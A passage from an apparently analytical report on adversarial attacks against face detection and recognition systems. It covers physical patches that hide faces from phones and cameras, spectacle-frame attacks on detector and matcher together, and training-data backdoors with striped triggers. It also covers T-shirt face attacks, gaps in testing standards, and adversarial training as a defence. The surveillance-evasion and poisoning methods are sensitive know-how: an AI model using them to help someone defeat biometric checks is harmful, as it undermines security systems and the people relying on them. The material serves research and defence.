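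That explains why the patch can look like a face, but not why it does. The reason may be how the detector was trained. During training, a box counts as background if its overlap with a labelled face is less than 0.4. A box around the whole head is much bigger than a face-like patch inside it, so a detector that mistakes the patch for the face has learned to reject the bigger box.

The comparison images partly support this idea. Pasting an ordinary face photo onto a face had a considerable effect on detection, although Yang and colleagues say that it does not fool the detector. The three face photos reduced recall to between 30.2% and 39.5%, while noise and four pictures of objects left it between 51.8% and 55.2%.

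They also tested patches computed on other detectors. Patches from SSD and RetinaNet cut recall to 29.9% and 28.7%, still a much larger drop than noise caused. A patch from Faster R-CNN cut recall to 3.8%, but that Faster R-CNN used the target detector as its first stage, so it was hardly a separate model.

### Phones, a laptop and a surveillance camera

Ma and colleagues printed their computed patches and tested them on products whose makers don't disclose how their detectors work. Seventeen people with varied faces took part. The devices were an iPhone, phones from Samsung, Xiaomi and Vivo, a laptop, and a surveillance camera that also measures temperature. They report that the software on every device detected bare faces but missed those with the patches.

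None of the ten kinds of random pattern tried as a control hid a face. For example, the payment app Alipay prompted a man wearing random patterns to adjust the angle of his face, but reported no face when he wore the computed ones. The effect therefore comes from the computed pattern and not just from covering the skin.

These product tests are hard to weigh because Ma and colleagues show example pictures and describe the results as consistent, but publish no success rate for any phone, the laptop's camera app or the surveillance camera. Their rates come from two research detectors, Light-DSFD and Yoloface, which they ran on the laptop as black boxes. They took 200 photos each at 30, 60 and 90 centimetres. They emphasise the result at 60 centimetres, where the detector missed the face in 195 of 200 photos (97.5%). At every distance, their patches did better than those of Kaziakhmedov and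 colleagues and those from an earlier black-box attack.

They also counted frames in four demonstration videos, which all used the same detector and lighting. They set the confidence threshold to match a typical commercial system's.

| Video | Frames | Frames in which the detector found the face |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, 30 cm | 575 | 3 (0.5%) |
| Patch, 60 cm | 645 | 11 (1.7%) |
| Patch, 90 cm | 352 | 19 (5.4%) |
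| No patch, all three distances | 647 | 647 (100%) |

Detection is about ten times as frequent at 90 centimetres as at 30, though still rare. Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so these counts represent far fewer independent tests than they seem to. When a camera films someone for several seconds, a single detection may be enough.

In a further test, Ma and colleagues tried the patch on six newer detectors, including RetinaFace. They took 50 photos for each combination of light and distance and measured how much the patch lowered each detector's confidence. "Light" meant at least 100 lux, a threshold dimmer than most offices, and "dark" meant at most 10. The attack worked in most conditions, though YOLO8Face and DBFace resisted it somewhat in the light before failing in the dark. Darkness helps the attacker partly because detectors are less confident in the dark even without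 a patch. UltraFace could not detect faces in the dark even when they had no patch.

Distance had a less regular effect. In the light, the confidence of three detectors fell as the wearer moved from 30 to 60 centimetres and rose again at 90. The confidence of the other three rose steadily with distance, so the face became easier to detect. Ma and colleagues think the camera records the patch less clearly at a distance, and some detectors blur it further by shrinking the image. They warn that long distances, poor light or a blurred image could make the patches useless. They also found that smaller patches lost their effect quickly, which limits how inconspicuous a wearer can be.

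Faces turned to the side were easier to hide than frontal ones, because detectors are worse at finding them even without an attack. This favours the attacker, since people in a street rarely look straight into the camera.

### Cameras that measure depth or heat

The iPhone's camera app missed faces with patches, but its face unlocking still worked. Apple's Face ID projects infrared dots onto the face to estimate its three-dimensional shape, which a flat pattern does not change. Face unlocking failed on the other three phones, which rely on an ordinary camera. This failure is mild for security, because a phone that finds no face stays locked.

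Ma and colleagues suggest combining visible light with infrared or thermal images as a defence. A thermal camera records heat from the skin instead of reflected light, so a pattern of light and dark areas does not work against it (*AdvDyn*, 2026). An attacker must therefore defeat both sensors. Wei, Huang and colleagues had already tried to do this with general object detectors in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-Modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023). Their patch succeeded in 73.33% of cases against YOLOv3 and 69.17% against Faster R-CNN.

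In July 2026, Yu and colleagues published a similar attack on face detectors, called VIPatch. The face-analysis project InsightFace summarises it in *July 2026 Face Detection Papers* (2026):

| Physical test of VIPatch | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Combined system, with YOLOv8-Face and MTCNN | 97.27 |
| Combined system, with the detectors TFW and OpenCV | 100 |
| Distances from 1 to 3 metres | 92.51–100 |
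| Visible-light detection at 12,000 lux | 80.29 |

If these figures hold up, adding a thermal camera does not by itself stop someone who prepares for both sensors. The figures also extend the evidence from 90 centimetres to 3 metres. The lowest rate was in the brightest light tested, which is about as bright as daylight out of direct sun, so the attack may be weaker outdoors. InsightFace does not report the number of participants, so there is no way to tell how well a rate such as 97.27% would hold for other people. The attack also does not affect the iPhone result, because the iPhone measures shape rather than heat.

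### Success depends on the confidence threshold

A patch usually lowers a face's confidence score without bringing it to zero, so whether the attack counts as a success depends on the detector's threshold. If a patch reduces the score from 0.95 to 0.6, the detector misses the face at a threshold of 0.7 but still finds the face at 0.5.

Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, measured this effect on six detectors set to find people instead of faces. They computed a patch for each detector and pasted it onto 331 photos. To exclude misses caused by covering part of the body, they counted only photos in which the detector still found the person when a plain grey square of the same size replaced the patch. The table gives the share of those photos in which the patch made the detector miss the person. The first three detectors usually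 use a threshold of 0.5, and the highest tested was 0.7. The other three, which search for whatever a text prompt names, usually use 0.3, and the highest tested was 0.4.

| Detector | Threshold 0.1 | Usual threshold | Highest threshold tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 67.2 | 78.3 | 83.8 |
| YOLO26s | 40.7 | 65.3 | 67.9 |
| RT-DETRv2 | 34.7 | 61.9 | 68.6 |
| YOLO-World | 11.1 | 18.2 | 23.1 |
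| GDINO-Tiny | 4.5 | 63.6 | 81.2 |
| GDINO-Base | 3.6 | 54.9 | 77.4 |

Measured success rises with the threshold for every detector. For GDINO-Tiny, it goes from 4.5% to 81.2% with no change to the patch. These tests are white-box and digital, so they don't show whether the patches would work when filmed by a camera. But the reason for the effect applies to any detector that discards low-scoring boxes, including face detectors. Bose and Aarabi's attack on a face detector showed the same pattern on a small scale.

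The physical and patch studies on faces are hard to compare because they used different detection thresholds. Yang and colleagues used 0.99, Lu and colleagues 0.8, and Kaziakhmedov and colleagues 0.6 to 0.7. Yang and colleagues' patches would probably hide fewer faces at a threshold of 0.5, because a face that scored 0.9 would then count as detected.

An operator can make a camera harder to evade by lowering the detection threshold, but this also produces more false detections. Ma and colleagues note that many commercial systems instead discard poor-quality face images after detection, and expect this to make their attack more effective.

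### How far the tests resemble a street

Even if the patches worked on all 17 participants and those participants were a random sample, the true failure rate could still be as high as 16% at the 95% confidence level. Ma and colleagues chose their participants to be diverse, which is sensible but isn't random sampling.

The participants also cooperated. Ma and colleagues computed patches from photos of the people who would wear them, taken at the same three distances as the later tests. In the tests on newer detectors, participants held a standard set of poses and kept their eyes visible. A real attacker would also cooperate, since she wants to stay hidden, and could compute a patch for her own face. But she can't choose the camera's height, lens or distance, or the lighting. A new setting can also change success rates unpredictably. In Liang and colleagues' tests on 999 street scenes filmed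 from a vehicle, the success rate rose from 61.9% to 80.4% against RT-DETRv2 but fell from 65.3% to 38.7% against YOLO26s.

Some systems capture faces at short distances, where the evidence that a patch works is strongest. People stand within a metre of a phone, a payment terminal or a temperature-screening camera, and up to 3 metres from many entry gates, though guards at a gate may notice the patch. With a camera high above a street, a face 10 metres away may be only 14 pixels wide, and most of the patch's detail will be lost. A zoom lens would restore the detail of both the face and the patch. Without one, a face that small is probably of little use to a matcher anyway.

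No published test covers an unprepared camera filming a moving crowd, the case that worries police forces most. To test this convincingly, researchers would need to film at least 100 people walking towards a ceiling camera from 10 metres away, some with computed patches and some with random patterns. They would use a commercial detector at the threshold its operator had set, and report success for each person.

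## What a missed or false face does to a biometric or surveillance system

If a face detector misses a traveller's face at an airport gate, the gate stays shut and somebody notices, but if it misses a wanted person's face on a police camera, the control room gets no alert and the person passes unnoticed.

### Gates, watchlists and archives

*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) lists border control, phone unlocking and payments among the uses of face verification. In each of these, the system grants a person's request only after a match. A missed face therefore keeps out impostors, which engineers call failing safely, but it also keeps out legitimate users.

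When a biometric system misses a face, its security depends on the fallback. A traveller whom the gate can't process goes to a staffed desk, and a bank customer whose face the app can't find may be moved to a video call with an employee. An impostor who expects to fool a person more easily than a matcher could wear an adversarial patch to be sent to one. Disrupting the gate for other travellers is harder, because the attacker would have to alter their faces or tamper with the camera.

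A watchlist camera fails the other way. The wanted person asks nothing of it and gains from every miss.

When a detector misses a face during enrolment or photo search, that face is left out of the records. If a passport office's software finds no face in an applicant's photo, a clerk can ask for another. Software that processes a million photos unattended may skip the photo, and then no later search will return it. Kilany and Mahfouz note that agencies use face verification to stop people from obtaining several driving licences or passports under different names. This check can't find a duplicate if the first photo never produced a record. Running a different detector over the stored photos would fill in the missing record, but only if someone knows it is missing.

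| Use | The detector misses a real face | The detector reports false faces |
|---|---|---|
| Gate, phone or bank check | No entry, then the fallback | A failed match, unless the false face resembles the right person |
| Watchlist camera | No alert and nothing to review | Extra searches and possible false alerts |
| Enrolment | No record, or a second attempt | A record built from the wrong part of the picture |
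| Photo search | Later searches can't return the photo | Useless entries in the index |

False faces mostly waste the operator's time. Suppose one watchlist search in 10,000 ends in a false alert, and a camera sends 20,000 faces a day to the matcher. The operator then gets two false alerts a day. An attack that adds 500 false boxes to each of 30 frames sends another 15,000 crops within about a second. At the same error rate, this adds one or two false alerts, although crops of wall and pavement may match more or less often than faces do. Delay may be the bigger problem, because a real face could be stuck in a queue with 15,000 background crops. The attacks that produce so many boxes worked on image files, though, so they threaten photo archives more than live cameras.

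### Where the failure appears in the statistics

Biometric testers use two standard measures for failures that happen before any comparison. The failure-to-acquire rate (FTA) is the share of attempts in which the system can't capture a usable sample. In face recognition, this includes attempts where the detector finds no face. The failure-to-enrol rate (FTE) is the share of people for whom the system can't create a stored record.

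Testers measure the matcher separately. Its false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of genuine comparisons that it wrongly rejects, and its false match rate (FMR) is the share of impostor comparisons that it wrongly accepts. If everyone gets one attempt, the false rejection rate (FRR) and false acceptance rate (FAR) of the whole system are

$$\text{FRR} = \text{FTA} + (1-\text{FTA})\cdot\text{FNMR}, \qquad \text{FAR} = (1-\text{FTA})\cdot\text{FMR}$$

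With a failure-to-acquire rate (FTA) of 1% and a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 2%, the system rejects about 3% of genuine users. A patch that raises the wearer's FTA to 90% raises her rejection rate to 90.2%, but the matcher's error rate stays at 2%, so an evaluation that reports only the matcher's errors would miss the attack. The patch also cuts the chance of a false acceptance by about nine tenths, so a gate operator who tracks only false acceptances would see an improvement.

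False boxes are harder to classify. If the detector returns a piece of background instead of the face, the system has still acquired a sample, and the failure is likely to show up later as a non-match or a failed liveness check. During enrolment, the system may even count a record built from background as a success.

These rates are also averages, and attackers are rare. If one user in 10,000 wears a patch that works 90% of the time, the gate's overall FTA rises from 1% to about 1.009%, a change no operator would notice.

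The failure-to-acquire rate (FTA) of a street camera is usually unknown because there is no count of the faces it should have found. A gate can count the people who step up to it, but for a street camera somebody has to go through the recording and count the faces by hand.

### From frames to people

Physical tests of patches usually report the share of photos or video frames in which the detector missed the face. A police force needs to know the share of people who pass the camera without being detected in any frame.

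Suppose that the chance of a miss is 90% in each frame and that a person is in view for 30 frames, about one second of video. If the frames are independent, the chance that the detector misses her in all of them is

$$0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$$

so she has a 96% chance of at least one detection. If the misses are fully correlated, the patch either works in every frame or in none, and her chance of passing unseen stays at 90%. Other patterns are possible with the same rate per frame:

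| How the misses occur, always averaging 90% per frame | Wearers missed in all 30 frames |
|---|---|
| The patch fails for everyone at one point of the walk, for 3 frames | 0% |
| Independently in every frame | 4% |
| Independently, but at 99% for half of the wearers and 81% for the others | 37% |
| In every frame for nine wearers in ten, and never for the tenth | 90% |

The per-frame rate only sets an upper limit of 90% on the chance that the patch works in all 30 frames. Real footage mixes all four patterns. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, which raises the chance. A person walking towards a camera changes her distance and angle, and if the patch fails at any of them, the chance drops towards zero. Patches also suit some faces better than others, and even a modest difference between wearers has a large effect over 30 frames.

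The demonstration videos that Ma and colleagues filmed show how much the two measures can differ. Their patch hid the face in 94.6% to 99.5% of frames. But the clips were several hundred frames long, and the detector found the face at least three times in each of the three clips with a patch, so nobody passed unseen if one detection is enough.

Detecting a face once may not be enough to identify the wearer. The frame has to be sharp, and the matcher has to recognise her with a pattern over part of her face. An operator may also require several detections before searching the watchlist, to reduce false alerts. If the detector misses her in 90% of frames and the frames are independent, requiring three detections instead of one raises her chance of passing without a search from 4% to 41%. How well the patch works therefore depends heavily on a setting that the wearer can't check.

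### Fooling the detector and the matcher together

Someone whose patch fails to hide their face from the detector in a few frames can still avoid identification if the same patch also fools the matcher. Singh and colleagues designed an attack on surveillance systems for this purpose. They also designed two attacks for systems in which the face has to stay detectable, either because the attacker wants to pass for somebody else or because a missing face would set off an alarm.

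All three attacks use a computed pattern in the shape of a spectacle frame and minimise a sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{det} + \mathcal{L}_{match}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{det}$ depends on the face probabilities from the first of the MTCNN detector's three networks. The attacker uses it either to raise those probabilities, which keeps the face detectable, or to lower them, which hides it. $\mathcal{L}_{match}$ depends on the distance between the matcher's outputs for the attacked image and a stored one. An impersonator reduces the distance to the victim's picture, and someone avoiding recognition increases the distance to her own. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

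A pattern large enough to reliably fool the matcher also covers much of the face, so the detector may miss the face and never pass it to the matcher. The table gives the range of average face probabilities for five people, first with an uncomputed pattern of the same shape and then with the computed one. On clean images, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.93.

| Goal | Frame | Uncomputed pattern | Computed pattern | Success against the whole system |
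|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass for another person, stay detectable | Large | 0.47–0.55 | 0.85–0.95 | 100% for four people, 67% for the fifth |
| Avoid recognition, stay detectable | Large | 0.47–0.54 | 0.79–0.94 | 100% |
| Avoid detection and recognition | Thin | 0.66–0.82 | 0.39–0.55 | 100% |

The usual threshold for this network is 0.6. Large uncomputed frames fall below it, and large computed frames rise well above it. For thin frames, the uncomputed ones are above the threshold and the computed ones are below it.

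For comparison, Singh and colleagues attacked the detector and the matcher separately. Each attack always fooled its target but fooled the other component less than half the time, and the paper reports overall success below 50%. That figure makes sense for impersonation, where the detector has to find the face and the matcher has to misidentify it. It is misleading for a surveillance camera without an alarm, which fails if either component fails.

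The joint attack can still prevent recognition when the detector finds the face, because the same pattern also targets the matcher. If a pattern hides the face in 90% of frames and fools the matcher in 90% of the rest, the system recognises the wearer in 1% of frames instead of 10%. Singh and colleagues didn't measure this effect on video. They used five images of each of five people, had full access to both networks and edited the images digitally, so their perfect scores show that one pattern can serve both goals but not how often it would work in front of a camera.

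The more components an attack must pass to reach the matcher, the more chances it has to fail. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes AdvColor, in which the attacker holds a printed photo of a face up to the camera under specially computed lighting. AdvColor fooled the liveness check more than 96% of the time and the complete system 88% of the time.

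### How the detector changes attacks on the matcher

The detector also affects attacks that target only the matcher, because it determines which part of the picture the matcher receives. Kilany and Mahfouz cite a test of the matcher FaceNet in which carefully aligning the faces raised accuracy from 98.87% to 99.63%. A perturbation computed for one crop may be just as sensitive to changes in that crop.

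Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, tested this with 3,000 photos of 300 celebrities. They computed three kinds of attack on the matcher ArcFace using face crops from one detector, then ran ArcFace on crops from another. One of the attacks was LowKey, the privacy tool that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues examined. The table gives the percentage of LowKey photos that escaped recognition.

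| Detector used to compute the attack | Same detector in the system | MTCNN in the system | Dlib in the system | OpenCV in the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 100 | 100 | 96 | 66 |
| RetinaFace | 100 | 100 | 95 | 64 |
| MediaPipe | 100 | 57 | 99 | 22 |
| Centerface | 100 | 58 | 80 | 22 |

The paper's headline claim that the choice of detector can reduce success by up to 78% comes from its worst results, where success was 22% instead of 100%. Someone who protects her photos with LowKey can't know which detector a collector uses, so she can't tell whether they are reliably protected or barely protected.

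Besides the crop, the match threshold probably affects how often the attack succeeds. Photos attacked with MTCNN's crops had an average similarity of 0.56 to their clean versions when the system used Dlib, and 0.39 when it used OpenCV. The attack therefore distorted the matcher's output more with OpenCV, yet it succeeded less often, 66% of the time instead of 96%. Croft and colleagues set a separate threshold for each system, at the point where it wrongly accepts 5% of impostors, and the OpenCV system's threshold must be much lower. A border gate would use a far stricter setting than 5% and require a higher similarity for a match. That makes it easier to avoid recognition, so the choice of detector might matter less there.

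Croft and colleagues also found that perturbations aimed at the matcher slightly disturb the detector. In the main tests, they kept the crops from the clean photos. When they ran MTCNN again on the attacked photos, its boxes moved a little, with an average overlap of 0.93 to 0.94 with the originals. This shift weakened LowKey considerably because the attack had been computed for the exact original crop. The similarity between attacked and clean photos rose from −0.58 to −0.30.

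An attacker can prepare for an unusual detector by computing the attack over crops from several randomly chosen detectors and several ways of resizing the image. When Croft and colleagues recomputed the attacks this way, the success of LowKey computed with MTCNN rose from 66% to 90% against the OpenCV system. They took the random crops from the same software library as the detectors in the test, so a detector the attacker has never used might still weaken the attack. Even so, an unusual detector seems to be a weak and temporary defence for the matcher.

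### A detector corrupted in training

All of these attacks change the input to a detector that works as its makers intended. In a backdoor attack, someone instead tampers with the training data so that the detector behaves normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the image. The two kinds of attack need very different access, but backdoors are a useful comparison because researchers have studied their effects on complete systems in much more detail.

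Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, combined two face detectors, two liveness checkers and five matchers into 20 systems and tested 15 attack scenarios. They corrupted at most one of a system's three networks in each test. The attacks only cover impersonation. An insider registers while wearing a trigger, and anyone who later wears the same trigger can pass as the insider.

The most successful attack corrupted the detector. Le Roux and colleagues covered some faces in the training set with a faint striped pattern and rotated the labelled positions of the eyes, nose and mouth by 30 degrees. The trained detector still found striped faces but placed these landmarks wrongly, so the alignment software turned the faces to the wrong angle. The liveness checker accepted nearly all of the distorted crops. The matcher, which had never received such images in training, judged almost any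 two of them to be the same person. The overall success rate is the product of the three stages:

$$0.974 \times 0.976 \times 0.983 \approx 0.934$$

The detector's average precision on striped faces was 0.974, the share of detected faces that passed the liveness check was 0.976, and the share of pairs of different people that the matcher accepted was 0.983. A second attack trained the detector to report a face wherever a small striped square appeared. These false faces led to a match 71.8% of the time, so a false face can waste an operator's time and, if the same one is also in the records, produce a match.

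In the system where Le Roux and colleagues measured both figures, the uncorrupted liveness checker rejected 96% of genuine, live faces, which would make the system unusable in practice. Tested on its own, the same checker had an error rate of only 2.8%, so something about the faces it received in the complete system must have caused the rejections. The experiment shows that a fault in the detector can spread through the later stages, but the exact success rates may not hold for a system that works properly.

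Le Roux and colleagues also printed their triggers and held them up to a webcam. The false-face trigger worked in over 95% of cases when both the insider and the attacker used it. The trigger that moves the landmarks was unreliable, with the landmarks flickering between the right and wrong positions. In a separate test with a corrupted matcher and a beige sticky note as the trigger, the attack succeeded about 70% of the time when both pictures came from the same day and about 20% when they came from different days. The lower figure is more realistic because registration and use are rarely on the same day.

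### Faces on T-shirts

An attacker can show the detector a false face without computing an adversarial pattern. Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts*, printed 100 computer-generated faces on T-shirts. Eight people wore the shirts in front of a camera in eight poses, which gave 1,608 attack images. At a border, the attacker would wear a shirt printed with the rightful passport holder's face and keep it under a jacket until the last moment. The gate would then compare the passport photo with the printed face instead of the attacker's own.

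*Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) examines how often three detectors (Dlib, MTCNN and RetinaFace) find each of the two faces in the picture. The table gives averages.

| What the wearer does | Real face found (%) | Shirt face found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stands normally | 100 | 100 |
| Looks down | 96 | 100 |
| Wears a face mask | 97 | 100 |
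| Covers the face with both hands | 8 | 99 |

The detector easily finds the face printed on the shirt, but the attacker also has to hide their real face, which is harder. A face mask barely helps, and covering the face with both hands would attract attention at a staffed gate. A patch that hides only the real face from the detector would solve this problem, and Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues mention adversarial stickers as one way to do it. If the system receives only the face on the shirt, and that face is the photo from the identity document, the attack succeeds about 99% of the time on two face recognition systems.

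The usual liveness checks examine only the cropped face, and the best of five such methods still had an error rate of about 12.5% on the shirts. Ibsen and colleagues use the whole picture. They run RetinaFace to find faces and YOLOv7, a general object detector, to find people. The software then measures the vertical distance between the top of the lowest face box and the top of the highest person box. In a picture 720 pixels high, a person's box might start at row 60 and the real face at row 90, a difference of 30 rows. A printed face that starts at row 400 would give a difference of 340. The method flags an attack if the difference, after scaling, exceeds a threshold.

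This cross-check distinguished the attacks from 152 normal pictures of 19 people without error. The test was easy because everyone stood alone in front of a white wall. The method assumes that only one person is in view, which is reasonable in the small locked booths that some border gates use. In a crowd, it would mistake the face of a child standing in front of an adult for a face on a shirt.

The check gives no score if the software finds no face or no person. A patch that hides every face would therefore disable the check, although a booth could call an officer whenever there is no score. That rule would be useless on a street, where half of the people in view may have their backs to the camera. An attacker can also target the person detector. Ibsen and colleagues cite an earlier T-shirt pattern that hid its wearers from the object detector YOLOv2 in 57% of physical tests.

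### What official tests cover

An agency buying a face recognition system will probably look at its results in public evaluations, the best known of which come from NIST, the US standards institute. In *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025) write that NIST's FATE programme covers presentation attacks but "does not explicitly address adversarial machine learning". NIST's recognition tests do count images from which the software can't extract a usable face, so a poor detector lowers a product's results. But these are ordinary images, so a low failure rate doesn't show how well the detector would work against a computed patch.

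The international standard for presentation attacks, ISO/IEC 30107-3, covers anything a person presents to the capture device "with the goal of interfering with the operation of the biometric system", according to the definition quoted by Ibsen and colleagues. This includes a patch on the cheeks but not FacePoison, which alters a file and involves no presentation to a camera. The standard also defines the attack presentation non-response rate, which measures attacks to which the system doesn't respond at all. A laboratory could use it to record faces the detector missed.

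However, the standard lets the laboratory choose the attacks and prescribes only how to test and report. Laboratories have mostly tested impersonation with printed photos, screens and masks, where a non-response means that the attack failed, even though the same result would be a success for someone hiding from a watchlist. A product can therefore have an excellent report under this standard without ever having been tested against a computed patch.

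The 2025 challenge that Tremoço and colleagues organised at the International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB) tested adversarial images against face matchers and software that flags attacked images, but not against face detectors. The organisers computed the attacks on a public ArcFace model, then tested the entrants' systems on 44,000 images designed to avoid recognition and 220,000 designed to impersonate someone else.

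Tremoço and colleagues found that a plain grid of black lines drawn over the face prevented the winning matcher from recognizing it in 71% of cases, while SI-FGSM, a gradient attack designed to transfer between models, did so in only 14%. They did not report whether a detector would have found the faces behind the grid. In a complete system, the operator would get a failed match if the detector found the face, and no result if it didn't.

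### What EU law will require

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 goes further than these tests, at least on paper. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including the poisoning of training data and adversarial examples ("inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake"). The article therefore covers both backdoors and computed patches, and it applies whether a protester or a fugitive wears the patch. It does not set a pass mark or specify a test.

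The Act's high-risk category for biometrics includes remote identification systems, which identify people without their active involvement by comparing them with a database. Examples are watchlist cameras and police searches of recorded video. The category also includes systems that infer emotions or sort people by sensitive characteristics, which need a working face detector too. It excludes systems used only to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as phone unlocking and a bank's one-to-one identity check. A separate entry for border control covers systems that detect, recognise or identify people, but not the verification of travel documents. The strictest obligations therefore apply to uses in which a missed face triggers no alert.

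These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, as the *National Law Review* reported that month. Stand-alone high-risk systems, including the biometric ones, now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules has until 2 August 2028.

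## Whether training can harden the feature layers

Article 15 of the AI Act requires robustness but leaves the method to the provider. The best-established method is adversarial training, in which developers attack a model throughout its training so that it learns from the attacked images. This partially protects detectors but often makes them much less accurate on unattacked images. The main studies use detectors of people or everyday objects, so most conclusions about face detectors are inferred from that work.

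### One problem inside another

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss on clean images. Adversarial training sets a two-level problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\delta$ for the perturbation. The attacker solves the inner problem by finding the perturbation within the distortion bound that raises the loss most, and the developer solves the outer problem by finding weights that keep the loss low under that perturbation. Neural networks are too complicated for an exact solution, so the training software alternates between the two problems. It perturbs a batch of images using FGSM or an iterative attack, then adjusts the weights on the attacked images. It computes new perturbations for the next batch because the new weights have new weaknesses.

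A detector's loss has two parts, a classification loss for wrong scores and a location loss for badly placed boxes. In 2019, Zhang and Wang, in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, showed that an attack on either part harms both, since both depend on the backbone. However, the two gradients often disagree about which way to change a pixel, so an attack on the sum of the losses is a compromise. Zhang and Wang instead computed one perturbation to raise each loss and trained on whichever made the total larger:

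$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\delta\,\in\,\{\delta_{cls},\,\delta_{loc}\}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{cls}(x+\delta)+\mathcal{L}_{loc}(x+\delta)\big]$$

If the classification attack brings the total loss to 9 and the location attack brings it to 7, the detector trains on the image from the classification attack.

They tested this with SSD, a single-stage detector that has a VGG16 backbone like S3FD's, on PASCAL VOC, a photo dataset with 20 object classes. The table gives mAP in per cent, with a distortion bound of 8.

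| Training | Clean images | Attack on classification | Attack on location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, sum of the losses | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 |
| Adversarial, stronger of two attacks | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 |

The hardened detector keeps a useful part of its performance under attacks that leave the ordinary one with almost none. But its mAP is a third lower than the ordinary detector's on clean images, which are nearly all the images a real system receives.

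The adversarially trained SSD did better against attackers who didn't have its weights. On images attacked with perturbations from five other detectors, it scored between 49.2 and 49.5, no worse than on clean images. The paper gives no score for the ordinary SSD on the same attacked images, so it's unclear how much of this robustness is due to the training.

Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, addressed another imbalance. In a picture of nine people and one dog, an attack on the average loss mostly targets the people. Their attack averages within each class first:

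$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{j=1}^{n_c}\big(\ell_{cls,j}+\ell_{loc,j}\big)$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes in the picture, $n_c$ is the number of candidate boxes matched to class $c$, and the two terms in the brackets are the losses for box $j$. With one box per object, the dog now counts for half of the total instead of a tenth. The method also caps the loss for each object so that the attack doesn't concentrate on a single object.

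A face detector has only one class, so $C=1$ and the formula reduces to an ordinary average. Class weighting therefore does nothing for faces, though the cap might still help in a crowd. The results on PASCAL VOC, where most pictures contain few classes, are consistent with this. Under a ten-step attack on classification, the version with the cap alone scored 22.9 and the class-weighted version scored 22.4. On clean images, both scored about 24 points below the ordinary detector's 75.2.

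The protection also varied by class. Average precision under attack was about 32% for people, the class closest to faces, but only 3% to 9% for cows.

### Smaller steps and a broken defence

Li, Chen and Hu (2023) checked these methods most thoroughly, in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*. They noticed that earlier tests had used iterative attacks with steps as large as the whole distortion bound. If such an attack starts from the clean image with a bound of 8, each pixel value can only end up 8 lower, unchanged or 8 higher. They kept the bound but took 20 steps, each a quarter of the bound, so pixel values could also end up in between. They retested SSD on PASCAL VOC, and the table again gives mAP.

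| Training | Clean images | Attack on classification | Attack on location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| AARD | 75.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| Adversarial, sum of the losses | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 |
| Zhang and Wang's method | 55.3 | 19.6 | 38.1 |
| Class-aware method | 54.2 | 21.0 | 38.5 |

AARD, a defence from 2022, had a reported score of 41.5 under the attack on classification. When Li, Chen and Hu tested AARD's released code and weights with smaller attack steps and no other changes, it scored 0.7, less than a detector with no defence. AARD relies on a component meant to tell attacked images from clean ones. They found that this component works only on large perturbations, so a series of small updates gets past it.

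They conclude that earlier work gave "a false sense of security". That describes AARD well but is too harsh on the other two methods. In the retest, those two lost their advantage over plain adversarial training, but they still protect the detector about as well as it does.

### Starting from a robust backbone

Developers normally train a backbone to classify ImageNet photographs, then attach a detection head and train the whole detector on a smaller set of images with labelled boxes. The earlier defences used attacked images only in the second stage. Li, Chen and Hu pointed out that the backbone is already vulnerable when that stage begins, and that adversarial training needs a lot of data, while the PASCAL VOC training set has only 16,551 images.

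They start with a ResNet-50 backbone that other researchers had trained adversarially on ImageNet and released. They attach an ordinary detection head and train the whole detector on attacked images, but set the backbone's learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, to a tenth of the usual value.

The training saves time by calculating the gradients for the weights and the pixels in the same pass through the network. It uses each batch four times, updating both the weights and the perturbation each time. Computing a full ten-step attack before every update took many times as long and gave nearly the same robustness.

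These are the mAP scores for Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC with a bound of 8:

| Training | Clean images | Attack on classification | Attack on location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial, ordinary backbone | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 |
| Adversarial, robust backbone | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 |

The robust backbone raises the hardened detector's score by 11 points on clean images and by 13 under the attack on classification. With it, hardening lowers the clean-image score by about 11 points instead of 22. The attack on classification still cuts the hardened detector's score by more than half.

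Most of this robustness comes from the first stage of training. When Li, Chen and Hu froze the backbone and trained only the rest of the detector, it still scored 30.0 under the attack on classification. When they let the backbone change at the full learning rate, the score fell to 21.2, hardly better than the 20.0 they got from an ordinary backbone with the same optimiser, so the second stage can evidently undo the first stage's gains. Much longer training doesn't replace a robust start, since detectors with ordinary backbones still levelled off well below the recipe's scores.

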